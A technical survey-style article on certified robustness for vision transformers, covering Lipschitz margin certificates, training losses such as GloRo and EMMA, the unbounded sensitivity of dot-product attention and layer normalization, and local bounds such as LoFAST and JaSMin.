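# Certified and Lipschitz-constrained training of vision transformers

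## Robustness certificates and the parts of a vision transformer

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and classifies the image by repeatedly exchanging information among the vectors. As with other image classifiers, someone can often change its answer by altering the pixels by amounts too small to see. Certified training aims to build or adapt a classifier so that a calculation on the finished network proves, for a given image, that no alteration below a stated size, called the radius, can change the answer. Researchers have had fair success with convolutional networks, the older family of image classifiers, but less with transformers. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of this work, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) report that they know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable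 to those of convolutional models.

### Attacks and proofs

An adversarial example is an altered image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different answer from the network. An attacker usually finds one by computing how the class scores respond to each pixel, changing the pixels slightly in the most damaging direction, and repeating.

The obvious test of a defended classifier is to run such an attack and count the images it still classifies correctly. That count is only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack may find harmful changes that this one missed, and researchers have kept finding better attacks. Seven of the nine defenses in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) scored well because their gradients misdirected the attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) places that result in a longer series, in which Carlini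 and Wagner had already evaded ten detection methods and Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more defenses from 2018 to 2020.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) test a defense that classifies an image at several noisy resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, the defense classified 61.8% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found the surface too spiky for an attack to follow its slope effectively. They replaced the rule for combining predictions with a plain average, searched for harmful changes to images on that easier model, and applied those changes to the original. They also averaged the gradient over many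 random draws, took more steps and switched the loss function. These attacks reduced the same defense's accuracy to 11.3%. An evaluation can also make a defense look weaker than it is. A bug in the first version of their report let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size, until Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's developers, spotted it. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, has held up much better than other empirical defenses, but it comes with no guarantee either.

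A certificate is a radius, computed for one image, within which the predicted class provably stays the same. Brau and colleagues stress that this establishes that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a dog "cat" with a certified radius of 0.2, every image within 0.2 of that one also gets the label "cat". Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius. The true robust accuracy lies somewhere between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and those two figures can be far apart. A network may be hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier has an exact formula for the distance from an image to its decision boundary, but that distance may be too small to be useful.

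### How large a change

The phrase "no small change" requires a measure of size. Let δ denote the list of changes to an image's color values, which range from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), so that one of the usual 255 steps is 1/255. The l2 distance is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ (l-infinity) distance is the largest single change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 color values, so the usual test radii mean the following.

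| Distance | Radius | Decimal | What it permits on a 32 × 32 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 36/255 | 0.141 | One value moves by 36 steps, or all of them by about 0.65 of a step |
| l2 | 1 | 1.000 | One value goes from dark to full, or all of them move by about 4.6 steps |
| l∞ | 2/255 | 0.008 | Every value moves by 2 steps (an l2 length of up to 0.43) |
| l∞ | 8/255 | 0.031 | Every value moves by 8 steps (an l2 length of up to 1.74) |

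Work on Lipschitz bounds mostly reports l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, a convention that *LipNeXt* (2026) still follows. The l2 and l∞ distances are poor substitutes for each other. An l2 certificate at 36/255 implies an l∞ certificate only for changes of up to about two thirds of 1/255, far short of 2/255.

There are three main ways to obtain a certificate. Bound propagation passes the whole set of permitted images through the network layer by layer to compute guaranteed limits on the scores. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote, and its certificate holds with high probability. The third method needs the least computation at test time and starts from the Lipschitz constant, which the next few paragraphs cover.

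### From a margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores for an image x, let y be the class with the highest score, and let L be a Lipschitz bound, so that the score vector never moves more than L times as far as the image does. Suppose an attacker changes the image by an l2 distance r. The score vector then moves by at most Lr. To change the answer, the attacker needs some rival class j to catch up with y, and the most efficient way is to spend the whole movement on those two scores equally: the leading score falls by Lr/√2 and the rival rises by Lr/√2. The gap closes by √2·Lr. Any other split closes it by less, since two numbers whose squares add up to (Lr)² can sum to at most √2·Lr. The prediction therefore holds at every distance below

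$$\text{radius} = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

which is the margin divided by √2·L. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the rule in this form. For l∞ the divisor becomes 2L, with L measured in the l∞ distance on both sides.

An image whose two highest scores are 4.0 and 2.5 has a margin of 1.5. If L = 10, its certified radius is 1.5/(10√2) = 0.106. This is less than 36/255 = 0.141, so the image does not count toward certified accuracy at radius 36/255, even if the prediction is right and no attack has ever changed it. If L = 5, the certified radius is 0.212 and the image counts.

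A large margin alone does not prove that a network is robust. In Brau and colleagues' plot of the surroundings of a CIFAR-10 image, the margin of ResNet-56, an ordinary convolutional network, drops from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 in the same comparison certifies a radius of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not increase the certified radius, because L also grows tenfold.

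### Where the Lipschitz bound comes from

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant L is infeasible for trained networks of realistic size. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Researchers therefore use an upper bound on L, which is safe because overestimating L can only make the certified radius too small.

The standard upper limit on how much a network can stretch the difference between two inputs is the product of the limits for its layers. If one layer stretches the difference by a factor of at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, together they stretch it by at most L₁L₂. The factor for a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, and the factor for ReLU, the common activation that sets negative numbers to zero, is 1.

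Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants usually overestimates the network's constant, because the worst case of one layer rarely lines up with the worst case of the next. Consider a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, followed by a matrix that does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated this slack on a small convolutional network and found that it depended heavily on training. After ordinary training, the product was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012. After training aimed at certificates, the slack shrank to a factor of 1.4 and the median radius rose to 1.02.

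A residual connection adds a block's input x to the output of a branch g, giving x + g(x). If the branch has Lipschitz constant K, the block's constant is at most 1 + K, with 1 coming from the unchanged input and K from the branch. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, point out that this bound is exact only when the difference between the branch's outputs for two inputs points in the same direction as the difference between the inputs. In a space of many dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, and the difference then grows by a factor closer to √(1 + K²). For K = 1, that factor is 1.41 rather than 2, and the overestimate compounds with every block.

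Bounding residual blocks with the 1 + K rule lowers certified accuracy. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a plain convolutional network with six blocks reached 64.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, while a conventional residual network reached 60.3%. They then reduced the residual branch to a single convolution. The sum x + Conv(x) is one linear map, so its spectral norm can be estimated directly, without the 1 + K rule. This network, LiResNet, reached 65.5% and, unlike the other two, kept improving with depth. The change works because the branch is linear, whereas an attention layer is nonlinear.

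### Turning the certificate into a training target

Standard training minimizes cross-entropy. A softmax turns the class scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. This loss does not constrain L. Before computing it, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·cL to the score of every class except the true one, where c is the desired radius. This is the most that another class could gain on the true class when the input moves by at most c. The loss is then low only if the true class still has the highest score after the addition. Since L depends on the weights, gradient descent can reduce the loss by widening the margin or lowering L. If c is very large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but can't distinguish between classes.

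Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, gave the idea a different shape in a method they named GloRo. They append one more class, meaning "cannot certify", with the score

$$F_\bot(x) = \max_{i \neq y}\left(F_i(x) + \epsilon K_{yi}\right),$$

where ε is the target radius and K_yi bounds how fast the gap between classes y and i can change. K_yi is never more than √2·L and often less, because it uses the actual difference between the two classes' weights in the last layer. In the example above, with K = √2·L and ε = 36/255, the extra class scores 4.50 when L = 10 and beats the leader's 4.0, so the network abstains. When L = 5 it scores 3.50 and the prediction stands, certified. No training image ever carries the extra label, so ordinary training pushes the network away from it. Leino and colleagues also proved that a single global bound loses nothing in principle: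 if a network certifies a finite set of points with local bounds, some other network certifies the same points with a global one. Whether training finds that network is another question.

An implementation error can make a certificate wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct. The power method, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and approaches the answer from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues, who built a formally verified certifier, found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo. In one demonstration, that code certified a model on 98.42% of the MNIST handwritten digits at an l2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

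GloRo's loss has a practical weakness when there are many classes, since it pushes back only the strongest rival at each step. Hu and colleagues tracked which rival that was. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes, it changed from one pass over the data to the next for more than 30% of the images during the first 100 passes, against about 10% on CIFAR-10. Work on one boundary could undo work on another. Their replacement, efficient margin maximization or EMMA, raises all the rivals at once:

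$$\ell_{\text{EMMA}} = -\log \frac{\exp F_y(x)}{\sum_i \exp\left(F_i(x) + \tilde{\epsilon}_i K_{yi}\right)}, \qquad \tilde{\epsilon}_i = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{F_y(x) - F_i(x)}{K_{yi}},\, 0\right),\, \epsilon\right).$$

Here y is the true class, whose score gets no addition. The fraction inside ε̃ is the radius that the network can currently certify against class i, so the loss requires about that radius for each image, up to the target ε. If class i scores higher than y, ε̃ is zero and the loss is plain cross-entropy, which trains the network to classify the image correctly first. With scores of 4.0 for y and 2.5 for i, and L = 10, ε̃ is 0.106 and the score of class i rises to 4.0, equal to that of y. A fixed addition would have raised it to 4.50. With L = 5, the current radius exceeds the target, so ε̃ stops at 0.141 and the score of class i rises to 3.50. Training treats ε̃ as a constant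 when it computes gradients. Otherwise the raised score would equal F_y, and the original score of class i would cancel out.

The target radius rises as well. Hu and colleagues train for T passes through the data and set the radius at pass t to (0.1 + 1.9·min(2t/T, 1)) times 36/255. It rises linearly from 0.014 to 0.282, twice the radius they test, by the halfway point and then stays there. They found that a fixed handicap regularized the network so strongly that they had to weaken the data augmentation or shrink the training radius, and the results were worse overall. EMMA improved certified accuracy over the better GloRo loss only slightly on CIFAR-10 (66.2% to 66.3%, for LiResNet) but by more than a percentage point on Tiny-ImageNet, which fits the explanation about many classes.

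*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a loss for networks with a small Lipschitz constant L, which cannot have large margins on every image. The loss gives less weight to images that already have a large margin, which leaves capacity for the rest. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the median certified radius rose from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284 with the new loss. The paper's largest convolutional network, trained without extra images, classified 81.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and certified 70.6% at a radius of 36/255, 57.2% at 72/255 and 42.5% at 108/255. Certified transformers would need similar figures to match it.

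### Inside a vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the vision transformer from the transformer used for language, changing as little as they could. Their smallest model, ViT-Base, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters.

An image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 × 16. Each patch holds 768 color values, and one learned matrix, the patch embedding, maps them to a token, here also a vector of 768 numbers. The network adds a learned position vector to each token, since nothing else records where the patch came from, and puts one extra token, the class token, at the front. From there on, 197 tokens pass through every layer. A layer does two things in turn:

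$$z' = \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \text{FeedForward}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'.$$

Attention is the step in which patches exchange information. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value, which in ViT-Base are vectors of 64 numbers. To update token i, the layer takes the inner product of token i's query with the key of every token j and divides it by √64 = 8. A softmax then converts these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result for token i is the weighted average of all the values. Twelve of these calculations, called heads, run in parallel with different matrices, and a final matrix combines their outputs into one vector of 768 numbers per token.

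The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands each token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU), and maps the result back to 768.

Layer normalization (LN) takes each token's numbers, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division matters for certificates because when a token's numbers are nearly equal, their standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it greatly magnifies tiny differences between such tokens.

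The "+ z" and "+ z′" are residual connections, two per layer and 24 in all. Even if every branch, including its normalization, had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the 1 + K rule would give a bound of 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, for the whole stack. With the margin of 1.5 from the earlier example, the certified radius would be less than one ten-millionth.

After the last layer, the network normalizes the class token once more. The classification head, a single linear layer in a fine-tuned model, then maps the token to the class scores F(x), which are used to compute the margin.

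A convolution combines information from neighboring parts of an image much more rigidly than attention does. It slides a small grid of weights across the image and takes the same weighted sum at every position. Its design therefore builds in a focus on nearby pixels and the same treatment of every position, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks when trained on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet without strong regularization, but matched or beat them after pretraining on 14 million to 300 million images.

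The rigidity of a convolution helps with certification. Its weights are the same for every image once training ends, so the layer is one large matrix whose spectral norm can go directly into the product that bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. The same is true of the matrices in the patch embedding, the feed-forward block and the classification head. In attention, the weights that mix the tokens are computed from the image, so a change to the pixels alters both the values and the proportions in which the layer averages them. The softmax itself has a finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) puts it at 1/2, correcting a value of 1 in earlier work. But the scores that enter the softmax are products of two vectors that both depend on the image, and the attention layer as a whole has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible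 inputs.

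## How sensitive ordinary attention is

A small change to one token can greatly change the attention weights, and the weighted average then moves further when the other tokens are further apart. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) uses this to prove that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. An example with three tokens, each a single number, is enough to follow the proof.

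### A slope without a ceiling

Suppose the tokens are 0, a and −a, and every weight is 1, so each token is its own query, key and value. The first token's query is 0, so its three scores are 0 for any a. The softmax then gives each token an attention weight of 1/3, and the first token's output is the average of the three tokens, which is 0.

Now move the first token slightly away from 0, to t. Its scores become t², ta and −ta. Weight flows toward a and away from −a, and the average follows. The derivative of the first output with respect to the first token, taken at 0, is

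$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{0^2 + a^2 + (-a)^2}{3} = \frac{1}{3} + \frac{2a^2}{3}.$$

The 1/3 comes from the first token's own weight in the average. The rest, which is the variance of the three tokens, comes from the shift in the weights. The derivative is 1 at a = 1 and 67 at a = 10. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no Lipschitz constant L holds for every input.

The effect also occurs for finite steps. With a = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its weights from 1/3 each to about 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and its output rises from 0 to 5.8.

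Kim and colleagues prove the same result for tokens of any length, for several heads and for every p-norm, including l2 and l∞. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't change the result. They also used gradient ascent to search for inputs where a trained attention layer has a steep slope, and the slope kept rising for as long as they searched.

These steep places are rare. If the first token is at 0.5 instead of 0, again with a = 10, the softmax gives 99% of the weight to the token at 10, and the derivative is only about 0.75. This may be part of why transformers work well despite the theorem. However, a global Lipschitz bound has to cover the steepest place, and an attacker can search for it.

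### Layer normalization moves the problem

The layer normalization before each attention layer limits a. Before the learned scale and shift, a normalized token of d numbers has length √d, about 27.7 for the 768 numbers of ViT-Base. The scale and shift change this length, but they are fixed after training, so attention never receives arbitrarily large tokens.

But dividing by the standard deviation also has an unbounded slope. A token with two features, 5.001 and 4.999, has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.001, so normalization gives 1 and −1. Swapping the features gives −1 and 1. The inputs differ by 0.0028 and the outputs by 2.83, a thousand times as much. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, the factor would be ten thousand.

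*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) derives the general formula, in which the matrix of derivatives has a factor of one over the standard deviation. The paper focuses on stable training and reports that a single layer normalization could make training unstable unless the learning rate started low and rose gradually.

In practice, programmers add a small constant η to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. This does make layer normalization Lipschitz. Kim and colleagues prove an l∞ bound of

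$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\eta}} \cdot \frac{d^2 - 2}{d} \cdot \max_i |\gamma_i|,$$

where the γ's are the learned scales. With η = 10⁻⁶, d = 768 and scales of 1, this comes to about 768,000. They describe the bound as loose, but in the l2 distance the worst case is easy to work out exactly: around a token with no variance at all, the layer multiplies small differences by 1/√η, which is 1,000. ViT-Base has 25 layer normalizations, and multiplying 25 such factors gives 10⁷⁵ before any weight matrix has entered the product. Calling the layer Lipschitz is then correct but useless for a certificate.

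### The reply that pixels are bounded

The theorem may not apply to images, because their color values lie between 0 and 1, which also bounds the tokens computed from them. Wang and Ruan (2022) make this argument in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers via Cauchy Problem* and conclude that vision transformers are Lipschitz, unlike transformers for language. The derivatives of attention are continuous functions of the tokens, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a maximum. The argument also needs the constant η, because bounding the pixel values doesn't keep a token's variance away from zero.

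The conclusion is right, but it gives no value for the constant, as Kim and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier when they anticipated the objection. They also noted that each attention layer receives tokens from a different region, whose extent depends on the weights of all the layers before it. The tokens of every layer could be forced into the same region, for example with a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. But a sigmoid is almost flat for large inputs, so the gradients that training relies on would vanish.

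Wang and Ruan also tested attention empirically by replacing it with a one-dimensional convolution and training both kinds of network from scratch. The networks with attention were more robust to FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, but less robust to PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes many steps.

The missing value matters when a certificate depends on it. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) adapts PixelDP, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and derives its guarantee from differential privacy. The method needs a bound on how much a change in the pixels can change the values that receive the noise. Bounds for attention on limited domains exist, but they depend on the architecture and the domain, and none gave a simple limit in terms of pixels that training could enforce. The noise was therefore added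 right after the patch embedding, which is linear. In a trial that added it after the first attention block instead, the network learned to compensate for the noise. Accuracy on SVHN, a benchmark of photographed house numbers, stayed at the noise-free level for every amount of noise, and the method certified nothing.

### Growth with the number of tokens

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, put a number on the constant. Suppose that attention receives n tokens, none longer than R. Let V be the value matrix of one head, and let A combine its query and key matrices, including the division by the square root of the head's width. On this set, they prove, the Lipschitz constant of the head is at most

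$$\sqrt{3}\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n + 1) + n},$$

where the double bars denote spectral norms. For long tokens, the bound grows with the square of R and the square root of n.

The square root of n comes from the case where all n tokens put nearly all their attention weight on the same token. If that token moves by a distance r, each of the n outputs moves by about r, even if the weights don't change, so the combined movement has a Euclidean length of about r√n.

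To show that the growth is real, Castin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With V equal to the identity matrix, the constant is at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{n - 1}}{1 + (n - 1)\,e^{-2R^2\gamma}},$$

where γ is a positive number computed from the eigenvalues of A. As long as n is below 1 + e^(2R²γ), this is at least half the square root of n − 1. For the 197 tokens of ViT-Base, the condition holds once R²γ exceeds about 2.6, and the constant is then at least 7. In the language models BERT and GPT-2, Castin and colleagues found R²γ to be between about 100 and 1,000, so sequences of any practical length satisfy the condition. For vastly longer ones, a different bound takes over, which no longer depends on n but grows exponentially with R².

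The bad inputs are unusual, with one token on its own and all the others clustered elsewhere. When all the tokens are identical, the slope is only 1. Castin and colleagues measured the slope at real inputs by feeding BERT passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland*, and found that it grew roughly with the fourth root of n. On inputs they constructed to be difficult, with token vectors about as long as the real ones, it grew with the square root. In pretrained GPT-2, however, the slope could grow even faster, apparently because the token vectors became longer in longer passages.

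Layer normalization fixes R, since the length of its output depends only on the learned scale and shift. With tokens of length 27.7, n = 197 and both norms equal to 1, the upper bound is about 37,000 for a single head. If R were 1, it would be 54. The bound therefore depends far more on the length of the tokens than on their number. The R² dependence is real, because the slope in the three-token example grows at exactly this rate. But such growth requires special inputs, like those in the example. Castin and colleagues show that for nearly every arrangement of tokens, multiplying them all by a large factor concentrates each row of attention on a single token, and the slope then stays below about ‖V‖√n.

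Unlike a language model, a vision transformer normally processes the same number of patches every time, so Castin and colleagues suggest dividing its attention output by their bound. This would make the layer 1-Lipschitz on the inputs the bound covers. At R = 27.7, it would mean dividing by tens of thousands, which would leave little of the signal, so the proposal is practical only if the tokens have much smaller norms. Halving the side of a patch quadruples the number of tokens and doubles the bound.

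### LoFAST: a bound around one image

A certificate for one image requires a limit on how far the scores can move when that image changes by at most ε, not a constant that holds everywhere. In *Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention*, Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2024) compute such a limit with a method called LoFAST, which leaves the attention formula unchanged.

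Let X be the matrix of tokens that the image produces at some layer, with one row per token, and let X′ be the tokens after a change Γ = X′ − X of length at most ε. Write P(X) for the table of attention weights at X, and W for the product of the value matrix and the output matrix. With the residual connection included, and for one head, the layer computes X + P(X)XW. Its output moves by

$$\underbrace{\Gamma + P(X)\,\Gamma W}_{\text{weights held fixed}} \; + \; \underbrace{\left(P(X') - P(X)\right) X' W}_{\text{weights changed}}.$$

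With several heads, each adds its own pair of terms.

The first term keeps the attention weights fixed at their values for the original image, so it is linear in Γ. Its greatest possible length is exactly ε times the spectral norm of one large matrix, and Havens and colleagues call this norm ζ(X). The matrix combines the residual connection with all the heads, which gives a much tighter bound than adding up a separate norm for each. LiResNet, in the previous section, tightened its bound in the same way by merging the shortcut with a convolution, but here the merged matrix is different for each image. Havens and colleagues compute ζ with power iterations, so the earlier warning about stopping too soon also applies here.

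The second term isn't linear, and here they settle for an upper bound. It is at most the change in the weights times the size of the values. The size of the values is easy to limit:

$$\|X'W\| \le \|XW\| + \epsilon\|W\|.$$

For the change in the weights, they use the fact that the softmax never increases distances, which leaves the change in the scores. A score is a product of a query and a key. It changes because the query moves, because the key moves, and because both move together. With B for the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix, and k for the width of the head, the three contributions add up to at most

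$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{k}}\left(\|BX^\top\| + \|XB\| + \epsilon\|B\|\right).$$

The last part has two factors of ε, so it is negligible for small changes. Multiplying the two bounds and summing over the heads gives the bound on the second term. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) proves that the softmax at least halves distances, so this bound could be halved.

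The length of the tokens determines which term dominates. For the same three scalar tokens, without a residual connection and with ε = 0.1, the first term is at most 0.10 and the second at most 0.009 when a = 0.1. When a = 10, the bound on the first term is still only 0.11, but the bound on the second is 40.4. The earlier step of 0.1 moved the output by 5.8, so the true worst case is at least 5.8, and the bound is correct but may be several times too large. LoFAST is tight for short tokens and loose for long ones, and Havens and colleagues saw the same pattern in a pretrained vision transformer when they varied the size of its inputs.

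Applying the bound layer by layer extends it to a whole network. An ordinary forward pass on the original image supplies the matrix X for every attention layer. The limit on how far one layer's output can move becomes the ε of the next, and 1-Lipschitz layers in between leave it unchanged. If the limit for the network's final output is δ, the prediction is certified when the margin exceeds √2·δ. This is the margin rule of the previous section, with δ in place of L times the radius.

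Errors compound across layers. If every attention layer multiplied the bound by 1.5, a radius of 0.05 would grow to 0.17 after three layers and 0.57 after six, and the margin needed would be 0.24 and 0.81 respectively. The actual growth is somewhat faster, because the second term grows faster than ε and each layer starts from a larger ε than the one before.

### Why one fixed endpoint helps

LoFAST limits the distance between the output for the original image and the output for any nearby image. A local Lipschitz constant is a stronger guarantee because it limits the ratio of output distance to input distance for every pair of nearby images, including pairs without the original.

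A local Lipschitz constant can greatly overstate how far a function moves from its value at a given point. Suppose a function of one variable is flat except for a single step near that point, where it rises by 0.01 over a distance of 0.0001. The slope on the step is 100, so the local Lipschitz constant is at least 100, and the resulting bound on movement for ε = 0.1 is at least 10. But the function never moves by more than 0.01. A certificate needs only the maximum change from the original point, because an attacker always starts from the given image.

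Havens and colleagues compared LoFAST with a local Lipschitz bound from SpecFormer, a training method that penalizes large singular values in the query, key and value matrices. For one attention layer with its residual connection and ε = 0.1, the largest movement an attack found was 0.286. The upper limit was 0.294 with LoFAST and 197 with the SpecFormer bound.

Most of this gap probably has a cause other than the fixed endpoint. The movement found by the attack grew almost exactly in proportion to ε, from 0.0286 at 0.01 to 0.286 at 0.1, which suggests a smooth function with a slope of about 2.9 and no sudden jumps. A good local Lipschitz bound might therefore have come close to LoFAST. But the SpecFormer bound contains a factor that grows with the square of the number of tokens, much faster than the square-root growth that Castin and colleagues prove.

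### What LoFAST certifies

Havens and colleagues keep the attention formula but change much of what surrounds it. They replace layer normalization with a projection that shortens any token longer than √d to length √d, which never increases the distance between two tokens. A second projection before each attention head shortens tokens to a length of 1, to keep the second term small. The patch embedding and the feed-forward layers are 1-Lipschitz by construction, and the value and output matrices have spectral norms of at most 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. An ordinary pretrained vision transformer has none of these features, so LoFAST can't simply certify one as it stands.

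The main experiments use networks with 384-dimensional tokens, three or six layers, and four or eight heads, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, at l2 radii of up to 0.1. The patches are 16 pixels wide, so if the images stay at 32 × 32, each has only four patches, which is favorable for any bound that grows with the number of tokens. Limiting the value and output matrices was crucial. The strictest limit, 0.25, lowered the sensitivity but also reduced clean accuracy, because the network was no longer expressive enough. Adding layers improved clean accuracy but loosened the bound.

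For comparison, Havens and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose verifier that bounds each nonlinear step above and below with linear functions. It needs so much memory that they had to use smaller networks, with tokens of 128 numbers, and only 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. A dash marks a failed run, and they attribute these failures to numerical overflow.

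| Layers | Method | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | α,β-CROWN | 41.2 | 14.1 | – | 6.7 |
| 3 | LoFAST | 29.1 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 0.055 |
| 4 | α,β-CROWN | 42.9 | – | – | 13.3 |
| 4 | LoFAST | 28.9 | 11.9 | 0.8 | 0.077 |
| 5 | α,β-CROWN | 44.7 | – | – | 20.4 |
| 5 | LoFAST | 27.6 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.094 |

At the smallest radius, CROWN certifies far more images than LoFAST, and the gap grows with depth. LoFAST is more than a hundred times faster and still returns an answer where CROWN fails. CROWN ran out of memory with six layers.

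LoFAST and CROWN certify partly different images, so it helps to run LoFAST first and use CROWN only on the images LoFAST fails to certify. On CIFAR-10 with three layers, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.05 from 14.35% with CROWN alone to 20.03%, and cut the time per image from 6.06 to 4.17 seconds. On SVHN, the combination raised certified accuracy from 27.45% to 29.51% and more than halved the time. At radius 0.02, it saved time but did not raise certified accuracy.

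These radii are small for the field. Tests of Lipschitz-bounded networks usually start at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, where the best convolutional network of Lai and colleagues certifies 70.6% of CIFAR-10. The three-layer transformer certifies 3.0% at 0.1. The transformer is far smaller, so the bound doesn't explain the whole gap. But certified accuracy falls from three layers to five at every radius in the table, so adding layers alone wouldn't close the gap.

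### Bounds that use the attention map

The bound of Castin and colleagues depends on the weights and on the length of the tokens, but not on where the attention actually goes. Yudin and colleagues include this in a bound of their own. For one head without its residual connection or output matrix, they prove that the slope at an input X is at most

$$\|V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|M(p_i)\|\right).$$

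Here P is the matrix of attention weights, p_i is its i-th row, and M(p) is the matrix of derivatives of the softmax when its output is p. As in LoFAST, the first part holds the attention weights fixed and the second accounts for their change.

The new ingredient is the size of M(p), which says how easily a row of weights shifts. Yudin and colleagues show that it is at most

$$g(p) = p_{(1)}\left(1 - p_{(1)} + p_{(2)}\right),$$

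where p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest weights in the row. If two tokens share the weight equally, g is 1/2, the maximum. If one token has all of it, g is 0, since a small change in the scores can't dislodge it. If 197 tokens share the weight evenly, g is 1/197, because no single token matters much. Attention is most sensitive when it wavers between two tokens. The SpecFormer bound in effect puts 1 in place of this factor everywhere.

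For the three scalar tokens with a = 10, where the true slope is about 67, the new bound gives 134 and that of Castin and colleagues gives 625. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 625 covers every set of three tokens up to length 10, while 134 covers only this set. In theory, the new bound can grow faster with the number of tokens n, in proportion to n rather than √n, so Yudin and colleagues tested it on the large model ViT-L with 5,000 ImageNet images. It was tighter than the earlier bounds across heads and layers, because the factor g was small enough to outweigh the faster growth.

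JaSMin (Jacobian softmax norm minimization) turns this result into a training penalty. For every head in every layer, it adds to the loss the logarithm of the largest g among the rows of attention weights. This pushes attention toward the two insensitive extremes. For example, if g stays below 0.09, the largest weight in a row must be either below 0.1 or above 0.9. A second version penalizes the ratio between g and a similar quantity computed from the k-th largest weight, which favors spreading attention evenly over at least k tokens. Either extreme can slow learning, because the gradients that train the query and key matrices shrink there.

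Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet, with and without the penalty. The figures below are the percentages of CIFAR-100 test images classified correctly, with attack sizes measured in l∞ distance.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.05 | 27.47 | 13.11 | 2.10 |
| JaSMin, penalty on g | 88.83 | 32.58 | 18.90 | 3.62 |
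| JaSMin, penalty on the ratio, k = 10 | 91.08 | 30.29 | 15.47 | 2.45 |

All the robustness figures are attacked accuracy, and the paper reports no certified radius. Accuracy fell from 27.47% under four-step PGD to 2.10% under AutoAttack at the same perturbation size, which shows how much a weak attack can overstate robustness. The penalty raises accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 1.5 percentage points. On Imagenette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, the gain was larger, from 6.86% to 11.95%, while clean accuracy fell from 98.00% to 96.37%.

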